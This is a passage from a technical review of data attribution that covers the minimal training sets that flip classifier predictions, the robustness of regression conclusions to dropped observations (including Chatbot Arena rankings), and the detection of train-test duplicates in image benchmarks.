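| Hate speech | Word counts | 808 | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweet sentiment | Word counts | 345 | 177 | 99% | 91% |
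| Tweet sentiment | BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

The paper says that removing a set the algorithm found almost always flips the prediction. This is true for movie reviews with word counts, but for tweets with BERT features only about three quarters of the sets worked. Some of these sets were too small, the same problem that led Ilyas and colleagues to add 20% to their estimates. The simple version's larger sets flipped 73% of all the tweet predictions with BERT features, compared with 68% for the iterative version.

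The average set sizes also leave out test examples for which the algorithm found no set to remove. On essays, the averages cover only about the easiest tenth of predictions to flip. The algorithm may miss a set that exists because of errors in the estimated influences.

In a few cases, removing one training example was enough to flip the prediction. The classifier wrongly labeled one review negative, though it praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing one negative training review, which also mentioned sex and drugs but had little else in common with it, corrected the prediction. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets of training examples to contest automated decisions, for instance by arguing that an irrelevant training essay had lowered their grade. They point out that several different sets may each flip the same prediction, which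 would complicate such an appeal. If training is random, the set may also depend on the seed.

### Relabeling text examples

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) changes labels instead of removing examples. It uses nearly the same algorithm, but replaces the gradient of an example's loss with the difference between its gradients under the old and new labels. Yang, Xu and Yu tested it on four of the five text datasets, leaving out emotions, and on a table of loan applications.

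The algorithm found a set of training points to relabel for 99–100% of test examples in the movie, hate speech and tweet datasets, about 76% of essays and 61% of loans. After relabeling and retraining, the predictions flipped for 86–87% of the hate speech examples, 68–75% of the movie reviews and tweets, 49% of the loans and about 40% of the essays. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction". The body claims only that 2% was enough for many test examples.

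As with images, relabeling took fewer changes than removal. The table below compares relabeling with the iterative removal algorithm. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, then searched for sets of training examples that would change the resulting wrong predictions. These columns show the share of examples in those sets that had a wrong label, calculated from the average counts.

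| Dataset | Examples to remove | Examples to relabel | Wrong labels in removal sets | Wrong labels in relabeling sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 440.4 | 67.0 | 63% | 34% |
| Movie reviews | 636.8 | 138.5 | 46% | 38% |
| Hate speech | 411.6 | 49.3 | 83% | 87% |

The paper recommends relabeling partly because it leaves fewer examples to check. But a smaller set doesn't necessarily contain a higher share of errors. In the loan data, only about a third of the examples in the relabeling sets had wrong labels, hardly more than the 30% in the training data as a whole. The removal sets were larger but had a higher share of wrong labels. Relabeling a correctly labeled example can also flip a prediction, so a flip doesn't show that the old label was wrong.

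### Removal tests on neural networks since 2024

Later researchers have mostly used chosen removals to compare attribution methods. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) picks 100 test examples that networks classify correctly under all five random seeds. For each test example, it removes the training examples that an attribution method ranks highest, using six increasingly large sets, and retrains three times per set. It then counts how many test examples flip. This can take 1,800 retraining runs per method, although the researchers skip the larger sets once a test example has flipped. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls this a brittleness test and runs it on a three-layer network trained on only 500 examples.

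Most attribution methods score each training example separately and remove those with the highest scores, which ignores interactions between examples. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a whole set by how much more uncertain the target's output would become without it. To make the search practical, they use an approximation that picks examples one at a time and accounts for those already picked, so a near-duplicate of a chosen example adds little. They report competitive results on removal tests. Avoiding duplicates may not always help flip a prediction, though, because one near-duplicate left in the training set can be enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Their score also doesn't distinguish examples that support the prediction from those that oppose it.

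Language models usually generate text instead of choosing between a few classes, so researchers have to decide what counts as a flip. *DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". It then removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each affected entity, retrains the model and measures how often the model still repeats the false fact. The model repeated it less often when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler baselines did. The experiment always removes ten examples per entity, so it doesn't estimate the smallest set that would work. Planted facts may also be easier to trace than ordinary knowledge.

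*LoRIF* (2026) uses a different check on GPT2-small, a small language model. It removes 50 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, retrains after each removal with the same initial weights and data order, and compares the measured effects on 487 queries with the predicted ones. This tests whether a method is accurate for ordinary examples as well as those it ranks highest. It doesn't show how many examples a prediction depends on, which would require removing chosen groups.

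### Fragile predictions and rare examples

An image can have a small data support for two different reasons. Suppose a blurry photograph of a dog has an average margin just under 0.4, and the 40 training images that help it most have weights of 0.01 each. An unusual airplane has an average margin just under 8, and its 40 most helpful training images have weights of 0.2 each. By the shortcut described above, both have a data support of 40. The dog is close to the decision boundary, so many kinds of small changes could flip its prediction. The model classifies the airplane confidently, but nearly all of that confidence comes from 40 training images.

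Halving the dataset at random would leave about 20 of the 40 airplane images, and the datamodel would still predict a margin of about 4 if the other images had little effect. The prediction is fragile only if someone removes that particular group. More generally, networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 still classify most test images correctly, although deleting 250 chosen images flips about half of the targets. Small data supports therefore matter most when data go missing systematically, for example when an attacker chooses the deletions or a photographer never visits a certain place.

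The airplane fits the long-tail explanation that Feldman and Zhang tested, so its small data support doesn't indicate a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues suggest using data support to measure how much a prediction relies on memorization. But the dog and the airplane would get the same score on data support alone, so it is more informative when combined with the margin.

In the text experiments, closeness to the decision boundary only partly explains how many training changes it takes to flip a prediction. Predictions near the boundary tended to need fewer changes in both papers, but some confident predictions also flipped after small changes. In the relabeling paper, adding wrong labels to the training data made flipping sets smaller well before it noticeably reduced accuracy. A small flipping set can therefore be a sign of bad data as well as rare data.

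In one of its experiments, the researchers planted such a problem by giving each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and changing the labels of 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X to "default". On average, these altered examples made up 60% of the flipping set for misclassified test applicants with tag X, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. The researchers knew which labels were wrong, but with ordinary data, someone has to read the examples and judge whether they are mistakes or the only good examples of something rare.

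## Removing observations to overturn a statistical conclusion

Finding the smallest set of images that flips a prediction resembles a problem in statistics, which is to find the fewest observations one must remove from a published study to overturn its conclusion. The conclusion usually rests on one regression coefficient, such as the estimated effect of a loan programme on household profits. Readers care about the coefficient's sign and whether it is statistically significant, meaning far enough from zero that chance alone would rarely produce it.

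Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest share of a sample whose removal changes the sign of an estimate, changes its significance, or produces a significant result of the opposite sign. Trying every set is again impractical, because a sample of 400 observations has over a billion sets of four, which would take 33 years to check at one second each.

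### Scoring each observation

The method describes a sample by an inclusion vector whose entries, called weights, can also take values between 0 and 1, so one can differentiate the estimate with respect to each weight. The derivative at the full sample, where every weight is 1, is the observation's influence score ψ. For a small set D,

estimate without D ≈ estimate on all the data − sum of the scores in D

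To flip a positive estimate, an analyst adds up the scores from the highest down until the total exceeds the estimate, as in Yang and colleagues' simple algorithm for text classifiers. The analyst then removes those observations and reruns the analysis. If the sign flips, the conclusion depends on those observations, however rough the approximation was. To test significance instead of sign, the analyst applies the same steps to the end of the confidence interval nearest zero. The method works for any estimator defined by smooth equations, which covers most regressions in economics.

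For ordinary least squares, the score has a simple formula. With one explanatory variable x and no intercept, the slope for weights w is

θ(w) = Σ wₙxₙyₙ / Σ wₙxₙ²

Differentiating with respect to wₙ and setting all the weights to 1 gives

ψₙ = xₙ(yₙ − θxₙ) / Σ xᵢ²

The term in brackets is the residual, the vertical distance from the point to the fitted line. An observation therefore needs both a large residual and an x far from zero to get a high score. If the regression has an intercept, the score uses x minus its average instead of x.

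In a small example with eight points, the squares of x add up to 20 and the products xy add up to 8, so the slope is 0.4.

| Point | x | y | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| B | −2 | −3 | −2.2 | 0.22 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.07 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| F | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.02 |
| G | 2 | −2 | −2.8 | −0.28 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

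B and H have the highest scores, which add up to 0.44. The predicted slope without them is 0.4 − 0.44 = −0.04, and the refit gives −4/12, or about −0.33. The sign flips as predicted, but the slope changes much more than predicted because removing B and H also shrinks the denominator from 20 to 12. The approximation is much better when the removed points are a tiny share of the sample.

### Re-analyses of published trials

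Broderick and colleagues applied the method to seven randomised trials that gave some households better access to small loans. The regression compares average business profit in the treatment and control groups. All sample sizes in the table below except Mexico's are approximate, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Country | Households | Effect on profit (standard error) | Removed to change the sign | Removed to make the effect significant | Removed for a significant opposite effect |
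|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 1,200 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 1 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 3,100 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 45 | 66 |
| India | 6,800 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| Mexico | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Mongolia | 960 | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| Morocco | 5,500 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| Philippines | 1,100 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 4 | 58 |

Refitting confirmed every change in the table. None of the original effects was significant, so the sign flips matter less than they seem to. In Mexico, removing one household moved the estimate from −4.5 to 0.4, a change well within its standard error. More surprisingly, removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, produced a significant gain of 7.0.

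Significant results can be just as sensitive. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, its public health insurance programme for low-income adults. A study of 23,741 survey responses found that winning improved seven self-reported measures of health, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. For each measure, removing between 74 and 286 people (0.3% to 1.2% of the sample) reversed the estimated effect. For the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities, removing just 11 people made the result non-significant.

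Some conclusions were much harder to overturn. A study of Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor households, found that the payments raised consumption among recipients and their better-off neighbours. In the last period studied, the effect on recipients stayed significant until Broderick and colleagues removed 435 of about 10,500 observations, but the effect on neighbours lost significance after they removed three of about 4,300. The original researchers had already excluded neighbours with extremely high consumption, so trimming outliers had not made that result robust.

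The refit is an important check because the approximation sometimes fails. Broderick and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate Bayesian model to all seven loan trials together, and looked for observations whose removal would make the effects look more similar across countries. Removing the chosen 0.5% of the data made the estimated variation between countries rise sharply instead of falling. The estimate had been close to zero, its lowest possible value, where a straight-line approximation is unreliable.

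### Why standard errors miss this sensitivity

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across random samples of the same size. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the sample size N grows. The effect of removing the most favourable 1% of observations does not shrink, because 1% of a larger sample is more observations.

Let σ be the standard error multiplied by √N, a measure of noise that settles near a constant in large samples. The estimate is not significant at the usual 5% level if

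|estimate| / σ < 1.96 / √N

By the approximation, removing a share α of the data can change its sign if

|estimate| / σ ≤ T

where T depends on α and on the distribution of the scores. For α = 1%, T is 0.0266 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.0995. The two thresholds are equal at about 5,400 observations for normally distributed scores. In any larger sample, removing 1% can reverse a result that is only just significant.

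If a million measurements from a normal distribution have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero. But the largest 1% of the measurements average about 2.7, and removing them lowers the overall average to about −0.007. The sign changes even though the data have no errors or outliers, because the average is small compared with the spread of the measurements.

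By the same reasoning, findings of "no significant effect" are fragile in large samples, where a very small shift is enough to make an estimate significant. This partly explains why removing one or two households from the loan trials produced a significant effect in four countries' data or reversed a noisy estimate.

### Points that hide one another

Adding up individual scores can miss a small set of observations that matter only jointly. For example, suppose a regression without an intercept is fit to 22 points: ten at x = 1, y = 2; ten at x = 1, y = −2.2; and two at x = 10, y = 1. The slope is 18/220, or about 0.08. Removing the two points at x = 10 changes the slope to −0.1, flipping its sign.

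This can't be seen from their scores, because the two points pull the line so close to themselves that their residuals are small. Each scores 0.0083, slightly less than the 0.0087 for each point at x = 1, y = 2. Sorting the scores once and adding them up therefore selects all ten points at x = 1, y = 2. Refitting without those ten confirms that the sign flips, but doesn't show that removing only the other two would also have flipped it.

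Statisticians call this masking, and it also occurs with the repeated data points in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. One remedy is adaptive greedy selection, which removes the highest-scoring observation, refits, recalculates every score and repeats. In the example, it first removes one of the ten points at x = 1, y = 2. The two distant points then have the highest scores, and the sign flips after three removals. This is much closer to the minimum of two, but it requires a refit for every removal.

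Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* that greedy selection can still fail. Because it chooses observations one at a time, it may miss a group of observations that matter together but look unimportant individually. Neither procedure can rule out that removing some other small group would overturn the conclusion.

### Proving that no smaller set exists

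Some researchers have nevertheless used the one-shot method as proof that a conclusion is robust. A study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 observations, reported that changing its outcome would require removing at least 19% of the data. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) found a set of under 6% that did so. For a study of democracy and reported economic growth, with 3,895 observations, it reduced the figure from 5% to about 3%. As with data support, finding such a set gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. Certifying a conclusion requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no set below a given size would overturn it.

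Moitra and Rohatgi make the problem more tractable by allowing partial removal, with each observation given a weight between 0 and 1. They ask how much total weight one must remove to bring the coefficient to zero. Since removing whole observations is a special case, a lower bound on this weight is also a lower bound on the number of whole observations one must remove.

They prove that an algorithm can solve the problem exactly in time n^O(d³), where n is the number of observations and d the number of explanatory variables. The running time is polynomial in n when d is fixed, but the algorithm is impractical for all but the smallest problems. Under a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, the running time of every exact algorithm has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d.

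Approximate answers take less time. One approximation algorithm runs in roughly n^(d + constant) time and, with high probability, is off by at most 12εn + 1 observations. This guarantee requires that no candidate regression line or plane passes almost exactly through more than a fraction ε of the points. With ε = 0.001, the error is at most about 1.2% of the sample. A second algorithm has an error of at most 3εn + 1, and the exponent of n in its running time does not grow with d, but it needs a stronger assumption about the data.

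In their experiments, Moitra and Rohatgi used modified versions whose upper and lower bounds hold without these assumptions. They tested these versions on Boston Housing, a standard dataset of house values, with every pair of features as explanatory variables. For most pairs, the upper bound was at most twice the lower bound. They also certified that some conclusions would survive the removal of as much as half the data.

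Freund and Hopkins used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to search for the largest set of observations one can keep while the coefficient has the opposite sign. Gurobi repeatedly divides the possible solutions into smaller regions and calculates a limit on how many observations any solution in each region could keep. When no region's limit exceeds the size of the best set found, the answer is exact. On the Boston Housing regressions, the upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other in 94% of cases, compared with 8% for Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithms.

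A regression on a single yes-or-no treatment is much easier, because the coefficient is the difference between two averages. Removing the k treated people with the highest outcomes lowers the treated group's average the most, so the only remaining question is how many people to remove from each group. Freund and Hopkins have an exact method for this case that scales to millions of observations. It found the minimum number of removals for all seven loan trials, and in several of them that minimum was smaller than the number Broderick and colleagues had found.

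Freund and Hopkins often could not obtain useful lower bounds for regressions with more than two or three explanatory variables. They obtained none for the incarceration regression, which has 48 dimensions, or the growth regression, which has 211. Gurobi also failed on artificial data with 1,000 points, four variables and a strong trend. Another of their algorithms, based on eigenvalues, gave a lower bound of 10% of the points for that data, but it did not improve the bounds on any real dataset.

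*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) studies the more general problem of how far removing k observations can shift the fitted coefficients in a chosen direction. If the direction picks out one coefficient, the problem is whether removals can flip its sign. If the direction is a new input, the answer gives the smallest set of observations whose removal pushes the model's prediction for that input across a decision boundary, which is the linear-regression version of data support.

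### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Removing a few observations can also change rankings. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applied the metric to gene-expression data, where removing a few cells changed the ranking of groups of genes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers.

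The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θᵢ and assumes

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Fitting the scores is a form of logistic regression, so every vote has an influence score. To test whether removing votes can change which model ranks first, Huang and colleagues start with the leader's closest rival, remove the votes that most favour the leader over that rival, and refit. With about 50,000 votes, the check takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

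| Data | Judges | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |
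| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to two much weaker models. Removing these votes made it swap ranks with GPT-4-1106-preview. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two was originally first, but removing a model's losses raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up. Huang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.1, compare both pairs of answers, and it chose the GPT-4 answer each time. The votes may have been careless or unusual, though two judgments from one model are weak evidence.

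The ranking was this sensitive mainly because the top two models were nearly tied. After the researchers deleted every comparison involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and mostly graduate students as judges, was the most stable language-model ranking. The researchers attribute this to the questions and the judges, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them could contribute.

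Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. These were more stable, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

### Whether a fragile conclusion is wrong

A conclusion can be true even if removing a few observations overturns it. The million measurements above came from a distribution whose average is positive, yet removing 1% of them reversed the sign of their average. As with image predictions, removing chosen observations is a much harsher test than removing observations at random. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset they tested, the leader never changed.

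Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep reporting the full-sample estimate, and they do not say that fragile results are invalid. They are concerned about whether a finding applies to other populations. Surveys miss some people for reasons related to the outcome, and a policy tested in one place may affect a slightly different mix of people elsewhere. If removing 0.1% of the sample can reverse the result, these small differences could reverse it too, provided they involve the people who most influence the result.

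Freund and Hopkins note that when removing a few observations overturns a conclusion, the original finding may be a false discovery caused by an unrepresentative sample, or it may be a real effect concentrated in a small part of the population. Access to loans, for example, might greatly increase the profits of a few businesses and do little for the rest. The number of removals doesn't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to examine the influential observations.

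## Finding test images that repeat training images

Researchers sometimes find a near-copy of a test image among the training images with the largest datamodel weights for that test image. This overlap, called train-test leakage, makes test accuracy a less reliable estimate of how often a model classifies unseen images correctly, because a network that has memorized a training image can correctly label its near-copy without having learned much about the class.

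If a share d of the test images have near-duplicates in the training set, then

measured accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on the other images + d × accuracy on the near-duplicates

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted about 800 near-duplicates of training images among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Most classifiers got 99–100% of them right. If a network has a measured accuracy of 93% and classifies all 800 correctly, its accuracy on the other images is (0.93 − 0.08)/0.92, or about 92.4%. The near-duplicates raise its measured accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points because it would probably have classified most of them correctly anyway. On a harder dataset, with a measured accuracy of 74% and 10% near-duplicates, the increase would be almost 3 points.

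### Why large weights point to near-duplicates

A network trained on a photograph usually fits its label and gives nearly the same output for a near-duplicate in the test set. If the photograph is left out of training, the output for the test image depends on less similar images. The margin on the test image therefore depends strongly on whether the photograph is in the training subset, so the regression gives it a large weight. For the same reason, when Feldman and Zhang compared networks trained with and without an example, the strongest influences were mostly near-duplicates.

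Ilyas and colleagues looked at the training images with the largest positive and negative weights for randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. Those with positive weights were similar-looking images of the same class, and those with negative weights were generally similar-looking images of other classes. Influence functions and related approximations often failed to find similar images. A large weight only identifies a possible repeat, because photographs of two different red cars can also look alike. Someone still has to check whether the two images show the same scene.

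### Crowd workers on CIFAR-10

For each CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and colleagues showed ten candidate training images to nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked the workers to mark exact copies, near-duplicates (such as shifted, zoomed or flipped versions) and images of the same individual object, even in a different pose. Images that shared only a type of object or a colour did not count. At 12 cents per task, the wages for 10,000 test images come to about $10,800.

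The paper's main text describes the candidates as the ten training images with the largest weights. But according to its appendix, the workers saw the five images with the largest weights and the five with the most negative weights, and the vast majority of the apparent leakage was among the five with the largest weights.

The researchers scored each pair by the share of workers who marked it, and gave each test image the score of its highest-scoring pair. Roughly 10% of the test images scored above one half, meaning that at least five of the nine workers had marked the same training image.

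Random mistakes can't explain this result. Even if each worker independently marked one candidate in ten by mistake, fewer than 1% of test images would get five marks on one candidate. Shared mistakes are more of a concern, because two cars of the same model can look like the same car to every worker at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has no record of where its photographs came from, so we can't check.

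### Map coordinates on FMoW

The satellite images in FMoW have geographic coordinates, so the researchers could measure how far each test image was from the nearest training image. About 20% of the 3,138 test images were within 0.25 miles of a training image and about 80% were within 2.6 miles, although the dataset had already been de-duplicated.

For any chosen distance, the researchers took the test images that had a training image within that distance and calculated the share for which the ten largest datamodel weights included such a neighbour. They compared this with the ten nearest training images in a trained network's internal representation, a standard way to look for leakage. Datamodels found more of the nearby pairs at every distance plotted. Unlike the crowd study, this check can measure how many pairs a search misses, because the coordinates identify all of them.

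Images taken near each other aren't necessarily duplicates, however, since a port and a stadium can be a mile apart. Networks trained on all of FMoW classify only about 34% of test images correctly, so at least 46% of the test images are misclassified despite being within 2.6 miles of a training image. The experiment shows that datamodels are good at finding images of the same area, but it doesn't measure how much those images raise accuracy.

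### The ciFAIR test sets

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, had already searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a single network. They trained it on the training set and found each test image's nearest training image in the network's internal representation. One annotator then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into four categories:

- exact duplicates, with nearly identical pixels
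- near-duplicates, which come from the same camera shot but differ in processing, such as colour or scale
- very similar images, whose differences are visible only at a second glance
- different images.

The annotator stopped after 20 different pairs in a row.

In CIFAR-10, this search found 286 test images with a duplicate of any of the first three kinds in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, the counts were 891 and 104, or about 10%. The rates for duplicates in the training set alone are 2.9% and 8.9%, though the paper's abstract describes the totals that way. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees.

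They replaced all these test images with new ones from Tiny Images, the much larger collection that both datasets came from, and called the new versions ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The training sets stayed the same. The table gives the error rates of six networks on the original and modified test sets.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
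| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet-272-200 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

On average, the networks lost about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. The abstract describes relative increases in the error rate as a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%", and the smallest increase in the results is 7.7%, not 9%.

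Memorized duplicates probably account for only part of the rise in error on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110 made no errors on the 286 test images with training duplicates, so deleting them would have raised its error rate by about 0.15 points. Replacing the duplicates raised it by 0.51 points, or 51 extra errors. Those errors must all be on the 325 new images, so the network misclassified at least 16% of the new images, compared with about 5% of the images that stayed.

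The new images therefore seem to be harder than the rest of the test set, even though Barz and Denzler checked each one by hand to avoid this. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had a similar result in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, where a ResNet-110 misclassified about 15% of roughly 2,000 new test images collected from Tiny Images. On CIFAR-100, duplicates explain more of the rise in error. ResNet-110's error rate rose by 3.2 points, and deleting the 891 test images would have raised it by about 2.3.

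### Why the CIFAR-10 estimates differ

Estimates of the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set range from 2.9% to about 10%, but they use different definitions. The crowd workers' instructions counted photographs of one object in different poses as leakage, such as a car photographed from two angles, while Barz and Denzler would count these only if the two pictures were hard to tell apart.

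The searches also differ. Barz and Denzler checked one candidate per test image instead of ten, and their stopping rule left the more distant pairs unchecked. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), a research poster, reports that their search missed some duplicates even under a strict definition. Its own search combined several measures of image similarity and found more duplicates in ciFAIR-10, raising the known total for CIFAR-10 by 68%, from 286 to 482, or 4.8% of the test set. In ciFAIR-100, it found only 4% more.

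Third, the annotators differed, and a single person applying written categories may be stricter or more lenient than a majority of nine paid workers. Nobody has varied these three factors separately, so the higher rate in the datamodel study is not evidence that datamodels are better than a network's internal representation for searching CIFAR-10. The FMoW experiment is the fairer comparison because it applied one definition to both methods.

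### Whether duplicates change the ranking of models

If every model classifies all the near-duplicates correctly, each measured error rate is the true one multiplied by 1 − d, and the ranking can't change. The ciFAIR results are close to this. The six networks kept the same order on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC swapped places, having been 0.01 points apart, or one test image.

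Rankings also stayed mostly the same on other test sets without near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the original CIFAR-10 images from their new test set and evaluated 30 models on it. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of deep networks, far more than duplicates could explain, but the order of the models changed little. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Four simple classifiers each lost less than one point and kept their order.

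A ranking could still change if only one of two models memorizes its training images. Suppose 10% of test images have duplicates in the training set. Model A has an error rate of 5.0% on the other images but gets every duplicate right, so its measured rate is 4.5%. Model B has an error rate of 4.8% on both kinds of image. B is better on unseen images but ranks lower on the benchmark. Barz and Denzler worry that this may have kept researchers from publishing smaller models that generalize well. Their experiment couldn't test this, because all six networks were large enough to memorize the training set. The ciFAIR leaderboard kept by the Computer Vision Group Jena is open to new submissions but lists only the same six.

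Comparing models trained on different datasets is less reliable, since each dataset may contain a different share of the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched for overlaps among seven image datasets. LAION, with about 400 million captioned web images, contained identical or nearly identical copies of 4.6% of the ImageNet images checked and 10.7% of those from OpenImages. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet images with near-identical copies, compared with 54.8% of a random sample. Some of this gap may exist because widely copied photographs are easier to classify, and only retraining the model without the copies could rule that out.

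### Duplicates with conflicting labels

Duplicates can also lower accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the training set, and 778 of these copies had a different label. A ResNet-50 network classified 29% of the 778 correctly, compared with 80% of the whole validation set. It got all 11 images with matching labels right. Leaving out the 789 images raised its measured accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

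A training copy with the wrong label should have a large negative datamodel weight, because including it lowers the margin for the correct class. A search limited to the largest positive weights would miss it. Searching by visual similarity finds copies with either correct or incorrect labels, but doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the margin.

### Audits since the datamodels study

Later audits have mostly searched by visual similarity, which requires at most one trained network. Many compare perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when an image is resized or recompressed. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) tested one such hash on a benchmark with known duplicates. The hash missed two duplicates and flagged no false ones, but on two real collections of aerial and satellite images it flagged some pairs that were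 not duplicates.

*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) used data attribution to detect leakage without retraining hundreds of thousands of networks. Its method, Forward-INF, briefly adjusts a trained network to do worse on the test image, then checks which training images it also does worse on. To simulate leakage, the researchers used training images as test images and checked whether each method ranked the identical training image first.

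| Method | Ranked first, CIFAR-10 | Ranked first, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 100% | 95% |
| Influence functions, best setting | 45% | 0% |
| TracIn, best setting | 6% | 10% |

TracIn often found similar-looking images but not the copy itself. It multiplies gradients, so an image with a larger gradient in roughly the same direction can outrank an exact duplicate. The test was easy for Forward-INF, since a simple pixel comparison would also find exact copies. The paper also suggests tuning the method on such copies. Its results don't show how many real near-duplicates the method would find in a benchmark.

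### What a search by datamodel weights misses

The crowd study checked only the ten candidates for each test image, so it would miss a duplicate with the eleventh-largest weight. It also could not find duplicates within the test set, because a datamodel has weights only for training images.

When the training set contains several copies of a test image, each copy is harder to find, because it gets little weight when subsets usually contain another copy. This is a bigger problem at α = 50% than at α = 10%, as in the earlier example of ten near-identical photographs. But α = 50% gives better matches for some other images, so searching with both values would be safer than choosing one.

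Some datasets have far more copies. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found 41 identical images in Virus-MNIST, a set of pictures made from malicious software. If 40 of them were in the training set, then for any one copy, fewer than 2% of subsets would lack all 39 others, even at α = 10%. Each copy would therefore get very little weight.

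Grouping the images by similarity avoids this problem, because a test image counts as leaked if any member of its group is in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware photographs, groups images by perceptual hash and puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

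A datamodel can also give little weight to a duplicate of a typical image, such as the plane against a blue sky. Failing to detect that duplicate distorts measured accuracy less, because the network would classify the test image correctly even without training on the duplicate.

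## Using datamodel weights to find subpopulations and compare learning algorithms

A search for near-duplicates uses only the largest weights in one datamodel. Comparing whole datamodels can reveal larger groups of images that depend on the same training data. Ilyas and colleagues represent each target by the vector of weights in its linear datamodel, and they call this vector a datamodel embedding.

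Suppose a front-view photograph of a truck has weights of 0.3 and 0.2 on two training photographs and zero on all the others. Another front-view photograph has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the same two. The two vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity, which ignores length, is 1. A side-view photograph of a truck depends on two different training photographs. Its vector is at right angles to the other two, so its cosine similarity with each is 0. All three photographs are labeled "truck", but their embeddings differ depending on which training photographs the networks rely on to classify them.

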